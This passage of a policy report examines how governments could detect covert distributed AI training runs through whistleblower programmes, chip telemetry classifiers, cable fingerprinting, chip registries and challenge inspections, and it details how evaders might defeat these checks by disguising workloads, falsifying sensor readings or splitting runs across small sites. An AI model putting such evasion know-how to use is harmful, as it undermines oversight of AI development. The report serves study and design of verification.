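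The full House does not appear to have voted on the Act by early December. Bills that haven't passed both chambers lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The sponsors could reintroduce the bill, and the near-unanimous votes suggest it would have a good chance of passing.

The Act would help against an evader who uses smuggled chips, but it covers only export violations. It would not reward or protect someone who reported a secret training run on chips bought legally in Texas. Rahman therefore proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

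### What existing laws protect

Several laws already protect people who might report an illegal training run. The table sets out whom each one covers.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Would it cover an illegal training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Yes for those employees, if the run exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
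| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected breaches of state or federal law | Yes, if the run breaks such a law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders, among others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Probably, if the developer releases the model in the EU |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and some other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety | Only if the run breaks another law, since none limits training compute |

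California's AI law has the narrowest coverage, protecting only safety staff. A secret developer is unlikely to employ a safety team, and the people who buy and install its chips would have to rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects employees but not independent contractors, whom an evader might well use at many of its sites.

The EU directive is better suited to distributed training because it covers contractors and suppliers. Its main gap comes from the AI Act, which largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer secretly trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and never released it, there might be no breach to report.

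None of these laws offers a reward, and they do little for someone whose employer threatens to sue over trade secrets. However, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

These whistleblower protections all depend on there being a law to break. The 34-node network's run is too small to fall under SB 53, and no US law requires anyone to register its sites. The run might therefore be lawful, and a Californian technician who reported it today might have no legal protection. A government that wanted reports about illicit training would first have to outlaw the training or make it an offence not to register the chips.

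### When the evader is a state

Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against companies and private groups but low against states. A foreign government won't pay the fine that would fund a reward, and no court can stop it from punishing an employee. It can also watch its staff, restrict their travel and threaten their families. Some insiders may believe the secret work protects their country.

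Insiders have nevertheless exposed secret weapons programmes. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave *The Sunday Times* his photographs of the plant in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents it had hidden from UN inspectors. Kamel returned to Iraq the following year and was killed within days.

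The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can keep even a huge project secret. Biopreparat, which did much of the work, employed about 30,000 people at its height. It had existed for some 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Counting him as the only useful reporter gives roughly one report in 450,000 person-years, or a p of about two in a million. Many of the staff knew only a small part of the programme, so the rate among people who understood it was higher. But even if p were a hundred times higher, 100 insiders would have only about a 2% chance of producing a report in a year.

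Britain and the United States confronted Soviet officials with Pasechnik's information, but they denied the programme existed, and a Russian president did not admit to it until 1992.

Defectors can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and US officials used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion. A false report about secret AI training could similarly damage an agreement between rival powers, so officials would need evidence from the site itself before accusing anyone.

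To attract defectors, governments could offer asylum, a new identity and a fixed payment that doesn't depend on a fine. They would also have to get the defector's family out. This would cost a lot per defector, but a treaty would need reports from only a few of them, and one senior engineer might know the location of every site.

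## Monitoring traffic and workloads, and inspecting sites

An insider can tell officials where to look, but one may never come forward. Officials could instead search for signs of the training itself, in the data that the sites exchange or in the behaviour of the chips. Once they suspect a building, someone still has to inspect it from inside.

### Slowing down the connections

Distributed training depends on the links between sites, so a regulator might try to slow those links. Rahman calculated the cheapest hardware that could deliver 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute in 740 days at several connection speeds, measured in megabits per second (Mbps).

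| Speed of each site's connection | Sites | Steps between exchanges | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | 4 | 9.5×10^24 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | 61 | 6.2×10^24 | $119 million |
| Chinese average (207 down, 47 up) | 38 | 25 | 6.0×10^24 | $34.3 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 19 | 6.4×10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 7 | 4.5×10^24 | $18.6 million |
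| 1,000 Mbps (1 Gbps) | 16 | 2 | 5.7×10^24 | $12.9 million |

Faster connections save money because the sites can exchange results more often. As connections get slower, the cost rises slowly at first, then steeply. Slowing the connection from 30 Mbps to 10 Mbps makes the run more than 20 times as expensive.

A cap would therefore have to be extremely low to stop a well-funded evader. A cap of 30 Mbps would cut the average American connection's download speed by 90%, from 310 Mbps, and its upload speed by almost half, from 57 Mbps, yet the evader could still complete the run for $119 million. Capping only businesses wouldn't work, because a site in the network can run on a household connection and there are too many broadband customers to audit. Rahman calls the burden on the public extreme and doesn't recommend a cap.

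The table also suggests that the $31 million estimate of the evader's costs is too high. A 100 Mbps line is slow for a building with $900,000 of hardware, and a gigabit line costs very little by comparison. With gigabit lines, 16 sites with 16 H100s each would be enough, and officials would have half as many sites to find.

Watching internet traffic is no more promising, because the messages between sites are encrypted and small enough that internet providers can learn little from them.

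### Reading the chips' own sensors

A regulator can learn much more at sites it already knows about. Nvidia's chips continuously measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and a few similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a program could use nine such readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other work. The readings reveal none of the owner's code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the chips.

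Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised almost half of the training runs as something else. The program classified 98.2% of its samples correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

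Training is hard to disguise because processing a token in training takes roughly three times as much energy as in ordinary use. To answer a request, a model makes one pass through its calculations for each token. During training, it must also work backwards to find out how every parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. An evader can spread that energy use over a longer time or do less training, but can't update the model without it. The chip's sensors don't count tokens, though, so the program has to infer training from patterns in power and memory use over time.

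The two researchers played both evader and regulator for five rounds. New disguises often worked at first, but the program caught all of them once it had learned from examples. A real evader would try a disguise the program had never seen, and against those it was right 95.2% of the time on average. Disguises that exploited knowledge of how the program worked lowered the detection rate to between 43% and 87%. The program caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips together, which is the more relevant figure for a 16-chip site.

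If secret training were rare, a false alarm rate of 3.1% would leave a regulator with mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 monitored servers are secretly training. The program would raise about 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. Watching each server for longer would remove random errors, but not the errors caused by a lawful job that always resembles training. Most training is also lawful, so even a correct alarm only gives officials a reason to ask what the model is and how large the run has become.

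The evidence is also limited so far. The runs averaged five minutes of chip time, on servers with at most eight chips, and Rahman is an author of both this study and the simulation of the evader. Scher and Thiergart had earlier judged that classifying chips by measures such as power use would probably be difficult against a state. A state that owns the chips could feed the regulator false readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them before sending and proves that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Those protections need more development before a regulator could rely on them against a state.

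### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A proposal published by the University of Oxford avoids relying on the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world:

1. A device on every cable calculates a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal what the data was.
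2. The inspecting side receives the hashes. The owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner sends that data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hash and that the work the owner declared would have produced it.

The device also rewrites small details of each message, such as its timing, because an owner could hide information in them. Passive splitters in the fibre let each side check the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a chip the other has made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Owners would also have to store all the original data for as long as the agreement required.

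This could work against distributed training at a declared site, because the site would have to send its updates through the monitored cables and the owner would have to explain them. It works only if the building has no hidden cables or transmitters, so inspectors or guards would have to watch the building continuously.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler use of the same cables, limiting how much data can pass through them. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal links but an external link just fast enough to send answers to users. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, the group's answers would need about 4 Mbps as plain text, far below the 40 Mbps or so that Rahman's evader needs. But according to Cankaya and colleagues, the usual format for sending answers adds about 200 bytes to every token. That would raise the requirement to more than 200 Mbps, so the limit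 would work only if operators switched to a more compact format.

Neither the chip readings nor the cable devices can find an undeclared site, because nobody will have installed the regulator's equipment there. Cankaya and colleagues describe undeclared computing as "fully outside" the scope of their work. These methods can stop an evader from using declared chips for forbidden training, so the evader would need hidden ones.

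### What would justify an inspection

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the tasks involved in enforcing an international agreement and concludes that finding hidden sites would be the first to become unworkable as sites shrank. It reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, the power drawn by about 10,000 H100s. The 34-node network would draw only about 0.65 megawatts even if all its chips were in one building. Epoch AI has located the sites of just 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

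Officials therefore need a specific lead before they visit a small site. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place suspected of a breach. A government can pass a law that lets its inspectors make these visits within its own borders, or it can ask a court for a search warrant. Between countries, the main model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows any member to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection.

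*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections has played a crucial role in making the treaty effective. But no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The power may have deterred some cheating, although its disuse could equally show that governments are reluctant to accuse one another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, prefer the second explanation. They observe that nobody requests a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspected country, and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically.

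Triggering inspections automatically would remove the need for a formal accusation, but power use and cloud records would rarely expose a site with 16 chips. Better triggers for such sites would be a batch of chips that stopped responding to location checks, or a purchase that did not match any declared building. A credible insider's report should also be enough to trigger an inspection.

The threshold for suspicion matters because inspections will be limited. In the early 1960s, when Moscow and Washington were negotiating a nuclear test ban, instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, as War on the Rocks recounts. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

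Applying the formula for insiders' reports to inspections gives a rough estimate of what different quotas would achieve. If one lead in 20 is right and the leads are independent, three inspections a year would have a 26% chance of finding a site over a 740-day run, seven would have a 51% chance and 18 would have an 84% chance. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. Matching that would take 45 inspections over the run, but only 11 if one lead in five were right, so better leads would help far more than a somewhat larger quota.

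### What inspectors would look for

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check in a data centre. Inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing speed and look for signs of tampering. If the chips kept activity logs, they could read those and any records of large training runs. The paper warns that an owner might hide hardware or falsify the logs.

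At a small hidden site, the identifiers matter most because inspectors can use them to prove a registration offence before anyone examines the software. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, without new technology, if they can get into the building.

A site that is within the limits and has registered its chips is harder to judge. Inspectors would have to show that it was working with others, and the training method may provide the evidence. In the basic version of DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Sixteen GH200s could perform only about 8×10^23 operations in two years. If inspectors found a model on them that must have taken 30 times as many operations to train, the site must have trained it with others, unless the owner could show that the model came from somewhere else. This test wouldn't work if each site held only part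 of the model, as in the Agora project.

The owner may have good reason to resist a search, because a company's model and training data are valuable secrets. War on the Rocks notes that inspections under a test ban would have given each side opportunities to spy. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out forbidden training but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Checking identifiers and counting chips would meet that standard. Officials should need stronger evidence before they copy the model, because that would reveal more than the standard allows.

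### Why officials should visit the sites together

Rahman considers challenge inspections particularly effective against distributed training because one site can expose the whole operation. The site may hold the network addresses of other sites, and inspectors can trace its chips to a seller and the rest of the batch. Invoices and rental contracts may show that the same owner or technician is involved at other sites.

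Closing that one site would barely affect the training. The 34-node network would lose about 3% of its chips, and a system such as Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when some sites drop out. Even closing half the sites would cut the network's local-equivalent compute by only about 40%, because training is more efficient with fewer nodes, according to Rahman's figures. The organisers would also notice that a site had gone offline and could move the other sites or erase their data.

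Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. After finding one site, it might be better for officials to wait, trace as many of the others as they can from sales and electricity records, and enter all of them on the same day. A month's delay would give the evader about 4% of a 740-day run, which is acceptable if it lets officials find most of the network. The delay would be harder to justify if the run were almost finished.

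Visiting every site at once, with three inspectors at each, would take 102 inspectors for the 34-node network, about as many as the OPCW employs, and about 14,000 for the 4,706-node network. At the salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for OPCW and IAEA inspectors, a team of 102 would cost $8 million to $13 million a year, before travel and equipment. A national police force could manage 14,000 on its own territory, but any international body would have to choose the sites most likely to hold records or coordinate the other sites.

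### What New START does and doesn't show

Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, as a clear precedent. Each country could make 18 a year. Rahman dates them from 2011 to 2022, but they ended in March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the pandemic, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. Russia suspended its cooperation with them in August 2022. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that talks on resuming them had begun in mid-2021 and failed. The treaty was due to expire in February 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

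In these inspections, inspectors followed an agreed procedure to count missiles, warheads and bombers at bases that each side had declared. They weren't challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues reasonably see them as a model for counting chips in declared data centres, but they are weaker evidence that a country would let foreigners into a building it had never declared.

Rivals have sometimes accepted more intrusive arrangements. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, scored arms treaties on the thoroughness of their verification and found that the highest scores went mainly to agreements between Washington and Moscow. It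 attributes this to political symmetry rather than to the danger of the weapons, since each side had equal reason and ability to insist on inspections. The United States and China might be in a similar position on AI, but a treaty with many members would probably have weaker inspections.

### How long secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

Governments have concealed large weapons programmes from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies for many years. The table gives approximate dates for four cases.

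| Programme | Time hidden | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 10 years, from the early 1980s to 1991 | Defeat in war, followed by inspections anywhere in the country |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 15 years to the first detailed insider account in 1989, and 18 to official admission | Defectors, foreign pressure and a change of government |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | About 17 years, from 1985 to 2002 | An exile group publicly identified the site at Natanz |
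| Iran's enrichment site at Fordow | Two to three years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies found it during construction |

Iraq shows how little inspectors learn if they can visit only declared places. The IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, while undeclared work went on in other buildings there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. Within months, they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter. But they needed information from a defector to know what to look for, and Iraq accepted the inspections only because it had lost the war.

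The Soviet case is closer to the problem with chips, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. British and American experts visited four of the programme's institutes in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions, and left convinced that the work was military. Their hosts denied it, and the visitors couldn't prove it. Inspectors who find 16 chips and a half-trained model may face similar denials.

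In Iran, inspectors contributed more once they had a lead. They asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric, and Iran refused for months while it renovated the building. When the inspectors took samples in 2003, they still found particles of enriched uranium that didn't match Iran's account.

A country can also refuse an inspection and accept the consequences. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal increased suspicion, but inspectors still didn't get into the sites.

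The record includes only discovered programmes, so typical concealment may last longer than the table suggests. It also leaves out governments that never started because they expected to be caught. For a training run, the Fordow figure is the most worrying, because even the quickest discovery of the four took about as long as a 740-day run, or longer.

### Where chips differ from uranium and germs

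Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly hopeful about applying nuclear experience to AI, and argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This preparation includes finding affordable ways to check hardware that preserve privacy, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can quickly extend it. But Baker mainly considers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. A run on 544 chips at 34 sites, or 256 chips at 16, would be a harder target.

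Computing leaves less evidence than uranium enrichment does. Iran couldn't remove every particle of uranium from Kalaye Electric, but an evader can erase a model and load 16 chips into a van. Inspectors who arrive a day late may find only an empty room and a record of high electricity use. But a chip with a registered identifier is much easier to trace than a sack of uranium ore, and an evader can't make more chips in a hidden workshop.

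Lawful use is also much more common. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, because the same cluster can train a medical model or help develop a cyberweapon. Inspectors judging such work might need the skills of engineers who earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. That would be a serious problem for an agency that had to assess what models could do, but an inspector with much less training can check whether 16 chips are on a list.

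Mistakes could do more harm than they would in an ordinary audit. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if its members treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. But if they dismissed every anomaly as a fault, the monitoring would stop deterring anyone. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on stages of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or bad faith, and recalls the mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq several months before the invasion and found no active programmes, but the governments that had already made up their minds went to war anyway.

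The greatest difference from nuclear inspections is that officials who discover illicit AI training late may be unable to recover what it produced. If they discover an enrichment plant after years of operation, they can dismantle it and look for the limited quantity of uranium it produced. But a model with 160 billion parameters takes up about 320 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on a portable drive. Once the organisers have copied it, seizing the chips prevents the next training run but doesn't recover the model.

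## How the measures work together against companies, private networks and states

Regulators have to find a training run before it ends, because seizing the chips does little good once the organisers have copied the finished model. No single measure is reliable enough to find a run in time, so the main proposals combine several.

### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures on how well each would work if a government carried it out and how much it would burden everyone else.

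| Countermeasure | Recommended? | Burden on others | Against states | Against non-state evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Yes | Low | Medium | High |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Very low | Low | High |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bandwidth caps | No | Extreme | Low | High |
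| Monitoring of internet traffic | No | Medium | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not measurements. Rahman doesn't define "high" or "medium", gives no detection rates for them, and rates a run on two sites the same as a run on thousands. The table has no row for financial investigation, although Rahman considers it very well suited to the problem.

The ratings for traffic monitoring fit the evidence, since the sites exchange little data and encrypt it. The "high" rating for bandwidth caps is harder to accept because it depends on enforcing the cap, and Rahman considers it infeasible to keep evaders off fast connections.

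Smuggling is the strongest reason to doubt the registry's "high" rating. Hundreds of thousands of chips seem to have reached China despite export controls, although no registry with random checks was tracking them. The "high" rating for whistleblowers fits a network with hundreds of sites better than one with 34, and their "low" rating against states is consistent with how long insiders kept silent about the Soviet biological weapons programme.

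Two of the ratings against states seem too high. A government could easily afford an extra $15 million, and Rahman's cheapest 10^26 FLOP network already complies with the memory limit. Challenge inspections work only if the state lets inspectors in. Against a domestic company, the "medium" rating may be too low, because officials with a good lead can get a search warrant.

### Six layers of verification

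For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed more than 20 ways of checking compliance, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the most promising methods into six layers.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep records of their own work | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
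| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs new sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
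| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for third parties to check |

Rahman describes all six layers as necessary for robust enforcement. Baker and colleagues claim instead that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that the others would add redundancy. They also say that evaders could probably defeat the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

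Each layer has to confirm that declared work is what the owner says it is, check that this work obeys the rules, make sure declared chips do nothing else, and make sure nobody has hidden chips. An evader will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so the system is only about as good as the weakest of these four checks. For example, excellent sensors in every declared data centre would not detect 34 undeclared sites.

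The six layers are also meant for larger targets than most of Rahman's networks. Baker and colleagues consider training that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. This scope includes the 10^26 FLOP network, which has 75,296 chips, but not the 10^25 FLOP network, which has 544. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

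### How one measure strengthens another

A measure that fails to stop an evader can still make them easier to catch by other means. The memory limit is the clearest example because it forces the evader to use more sites, which need more chips, payments and staff.

For a 10^25 FLOP run, Rahman estimates about 50% more cost and about five times as many sites for an equally good model. These estimates seem to describe different targets, since five times as many sites would cost far more than an extra 50%. At Rahman's prices, a site with 16 H100s costs about $807,000, so $46 million buys 57 such sites. The table shows both cases over 740 days, again assuming 30,000 random registry checks a year and a 1% yearly chance that each insider who knows about the run reports it.

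| | No memory limit | With the limit, same compute | With the limit, same model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 34 | 57 | 170 |
| Chips | 544 | 912 | 2,720 |
| Hardware cost | $31 million | $46 million | $137 million |
| Chance that a random check finds a chip missing | 88% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Chance that an insider reports | 36% | 50% | 84% |

The figures for random checks apply only if the chips have left their registered holders. The insider figures apply either way, but they depend on invented staffing levels.

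An evader can't easily avoid detection by training faster. To reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute in six months, the developer would need slightly more than the 625 sites and $441 million of Rahman's Llama-sized network. If 318 insiders knew about the illicit training, the chance of a report within those six months would be about 80%, compared with 36% for a 34-site network over two years.

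One measure can also weaken another. If possessing an unregistered chip is a crime, every technician who knowingly services one becomes an accomplice and has a reason to keep quiet. A registry law therefore needs to include immunity for people who come forward.

### What three imperfect layers can do

Suppose that three layers have yearly chances of 20%, 30% and 25% of exposing a particular run. The numbers are invented, but they show what combining layers can achieve. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three miss the run in one year is:

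0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42

The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 58%. Over two years the chance of missing the run falls to 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18%, so the chance of finding it rises to 82%. The best single layer would reach only 51% in that time.

In practice, the layers share causes of failure, such as a government that protects the evader. If there is a one-in-four chance that a government does this so thoroughly that no layer works, the chance of detection falls to 44% in one year and 62% in two, and it cannot exceed 75% however long the run lasts. If the government is certain to protect the evader but can only cut each layer's yearly chance of detection to a fifth of its value, the overall chance is 14% in one year and 27% in two.

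Layers can also fail together because they use the same records. If purchase audits, location checks and inspections all start from the same registry, a chip that never entered it may escape all three. Adding a fourth independent layer with a 25% chance of detection would raise the one-year figure from 58% to 68.5%, but a fourth that used the same faulty records might add nothing. The three layers that rely on people share a weakness too, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence can also coach them for interviews and hunt for spies among them.

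### A company aiming at 10^25 FLOP

A European company that wanted to pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations without telling anyone could buy 544 chips, rent 34 sites and begin training. It would reach the threshold after about nine months and have a finished model after two years.

The company would spend roughly $20 million more than at a single site to avoid safety evaluations and incident reports. Few companies would think that worthwhile. Evasion becomes realistic if the law forbids the run altogether, for instance during a pause.

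An insider is the most likely person to expose the operation. Its purchases are too small to stand out, and registering each site truthfully through a different firm would meet the registry's requirements. If 22 insiders know about the operation and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 15% in the first nine months and 36% by the end. If rewards raised each insider's yearly chance to 3%, these figures would be about 40% and 74%.

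For that to happen, the run must clearly break a law, and staff must know about an office outside the company that protects and pays them. Officials must also act within months. They could then use bank records to link the 34 firms to one owner, which would be slow without a name to start from.

### A private network aiming at 10^24 FLOP

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, six people could pool $1.6 million, buy 32 H100s and install them in two buildings, and neither site would be large enough to need registration as a cluster. They would reach the agreement's ceiling on training compute within two years.

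A registry with location checks has the best chance of exposing them, provided they bought the chips in unrecorded sales. Officials would see that 32 chips had stopped responding and could question the last registered holders. But the chips would have to be new enough to support location checks, and the registry would have to include small buyers, whom Fist and Grunewald's would exempt.

Without location checks, random inspections and insiders would each have about a 12% chance of revealing the network over 740 days, or 23% together. If the members registered their chips honestly as two unrelated owners, only the 12% chance from insiders would remain. In either case, the network would probably finish training its model. That model would use roughly a quarter of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, so failing to detect this network might do little harm.

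### A state aiming at 10^26 FLOP

A state may have no reason to build Rahman's 4,706-site network for 10^26 FLOP, because a single site with about 2,000 H100s could do the same work in 740 days at 40% utilisation. The site would draw roughly 2.4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect data centres, and its hardware would cost about $100 million instead of $3.8 billion. The state could also put the site on a military base. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let foreigners track chips in such places, even when the governments have nothing to hide.

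Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. This is the best preparation against a state, but chip counts would have to be far more accurate than they are now. The 2,000 chips are only 0.3% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China.

Foreign intelligence is therefore most likely to uncover the secret, probably through someone who knows the location. About 2,358 insiders would know about the distributed version. If they made useful reports at the rate seen in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the chance that one of them would expose it within 740 days is about 1%, rising to 62% at 100 times that rate. The single site would involve fewer people and be safer for the state.

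Someone senior would have to defect or agree to spy. Other governments would have to believe the report and either get inspectors in or find enough evidence without them. All this would have to happen within two years, about as quickly as Western agencies found Fordow. Baker and colleagues list what other governments could do if the state refused access, from imposing sanctions and export controls to resuming the forbidden work themselves or attacking the site.

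### Who would do the work and who would pay

A lead is useful only if an official has time to follow it. In the three-layer example, if officials could pursue only half of the leads, the chance of detection would fall from 58% to 33% over one year and from 82% to 55% over two.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in 2026 that the agency's enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*). Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the figures for the whole agency.

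| | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the increase. BIS may not get the full amount, since it did not the previous year. According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), BIS asked for $303 million for 2026 and wanted to raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30. It received about three-quarters of the money and ended up with 25 enforcement officials abroad.

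Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Kessler's figures support this, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than twice the 2026 enforcement budget. But established companies paid the three large settlements in the testimony, which involved chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics. Private networks and foreign states are much less likely to pay.

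Nobody appears to have published the cost of an inspectorate for AI chips. The BIS request of $301 million for 669 positions suggests a rough figure of $450,000 per position, including all expenses such as travel and offices. Suppose the world has 3,100 small registered clusters, the lower of the two illustrative counts used earlier for the size limit, and each team of three inspectors visits 40 a year. Visiting every cluster once a year would take about 230 inspectors and cost about $105 million. Random registry checks would add about $17 million a year and location servers up to $12.5 million, for a total of roughly $135 million. With 16,000 clusters, the inspectors alone would cost about $540 million a year.

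Taxpayers or chip owners could fund the inspectorate. Spread over the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents, $135 million a year is about $9 each, which is trivial beside the price of a $25,000 chip. A fee on chips would also give the inspectorate an income that didn't depend on fines. The owners of the largest data centres would pay most of it, and might reasonably object that the inspectors spend most of their time elsewhere.

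### How the controls weaken over time

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how easily each could be reversed. Bad chip monitoring is reversible, because better monitoring can replace it. The spread of chips and advances in distributed training would be difficult to reverse. More efficient algorithms would be almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know how they work.

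Better algorithms shrink the network that officials have to find, as well as making a compute threshold out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, what takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.1×10^24 in two years. An evader could then replace 34 sites and 544 chips with something close to the two-site, 32-chip network. The chance that an insider reports would fall from 36% to about 12%, and the chance that a random check finds a missing chip would fall from 88% to about 12%. At the 50% annual progress that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, the same change would take about five and a half years.

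Restrictions on research could slow progress in distributed training, but many people want the research to continue. Dean Ball points out in his Hyperdimensional essay that large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all gain from better distributed training. Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model that it never releases, then use it to train a small one that stays below the threshold. Training the teacher would still break a limit on training, but a regulator who examined only released models would miss it.

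Wider chip ownership also weakens controls. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, and that may remain true even as the number of chips elsewhere grows. If 1% of the world's chips stay untracked and the stock doubles, the number available to evaders also doubles. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. A purchase of 16 chips would then be unusual enough to notice, but hospitals and universities would depend more on a few large companies.

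Barnett finds no clear point at which control would be lost. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, starting with chip tracking, which would be useful even if governments never decided to restrict training.

### The case against controlling compute

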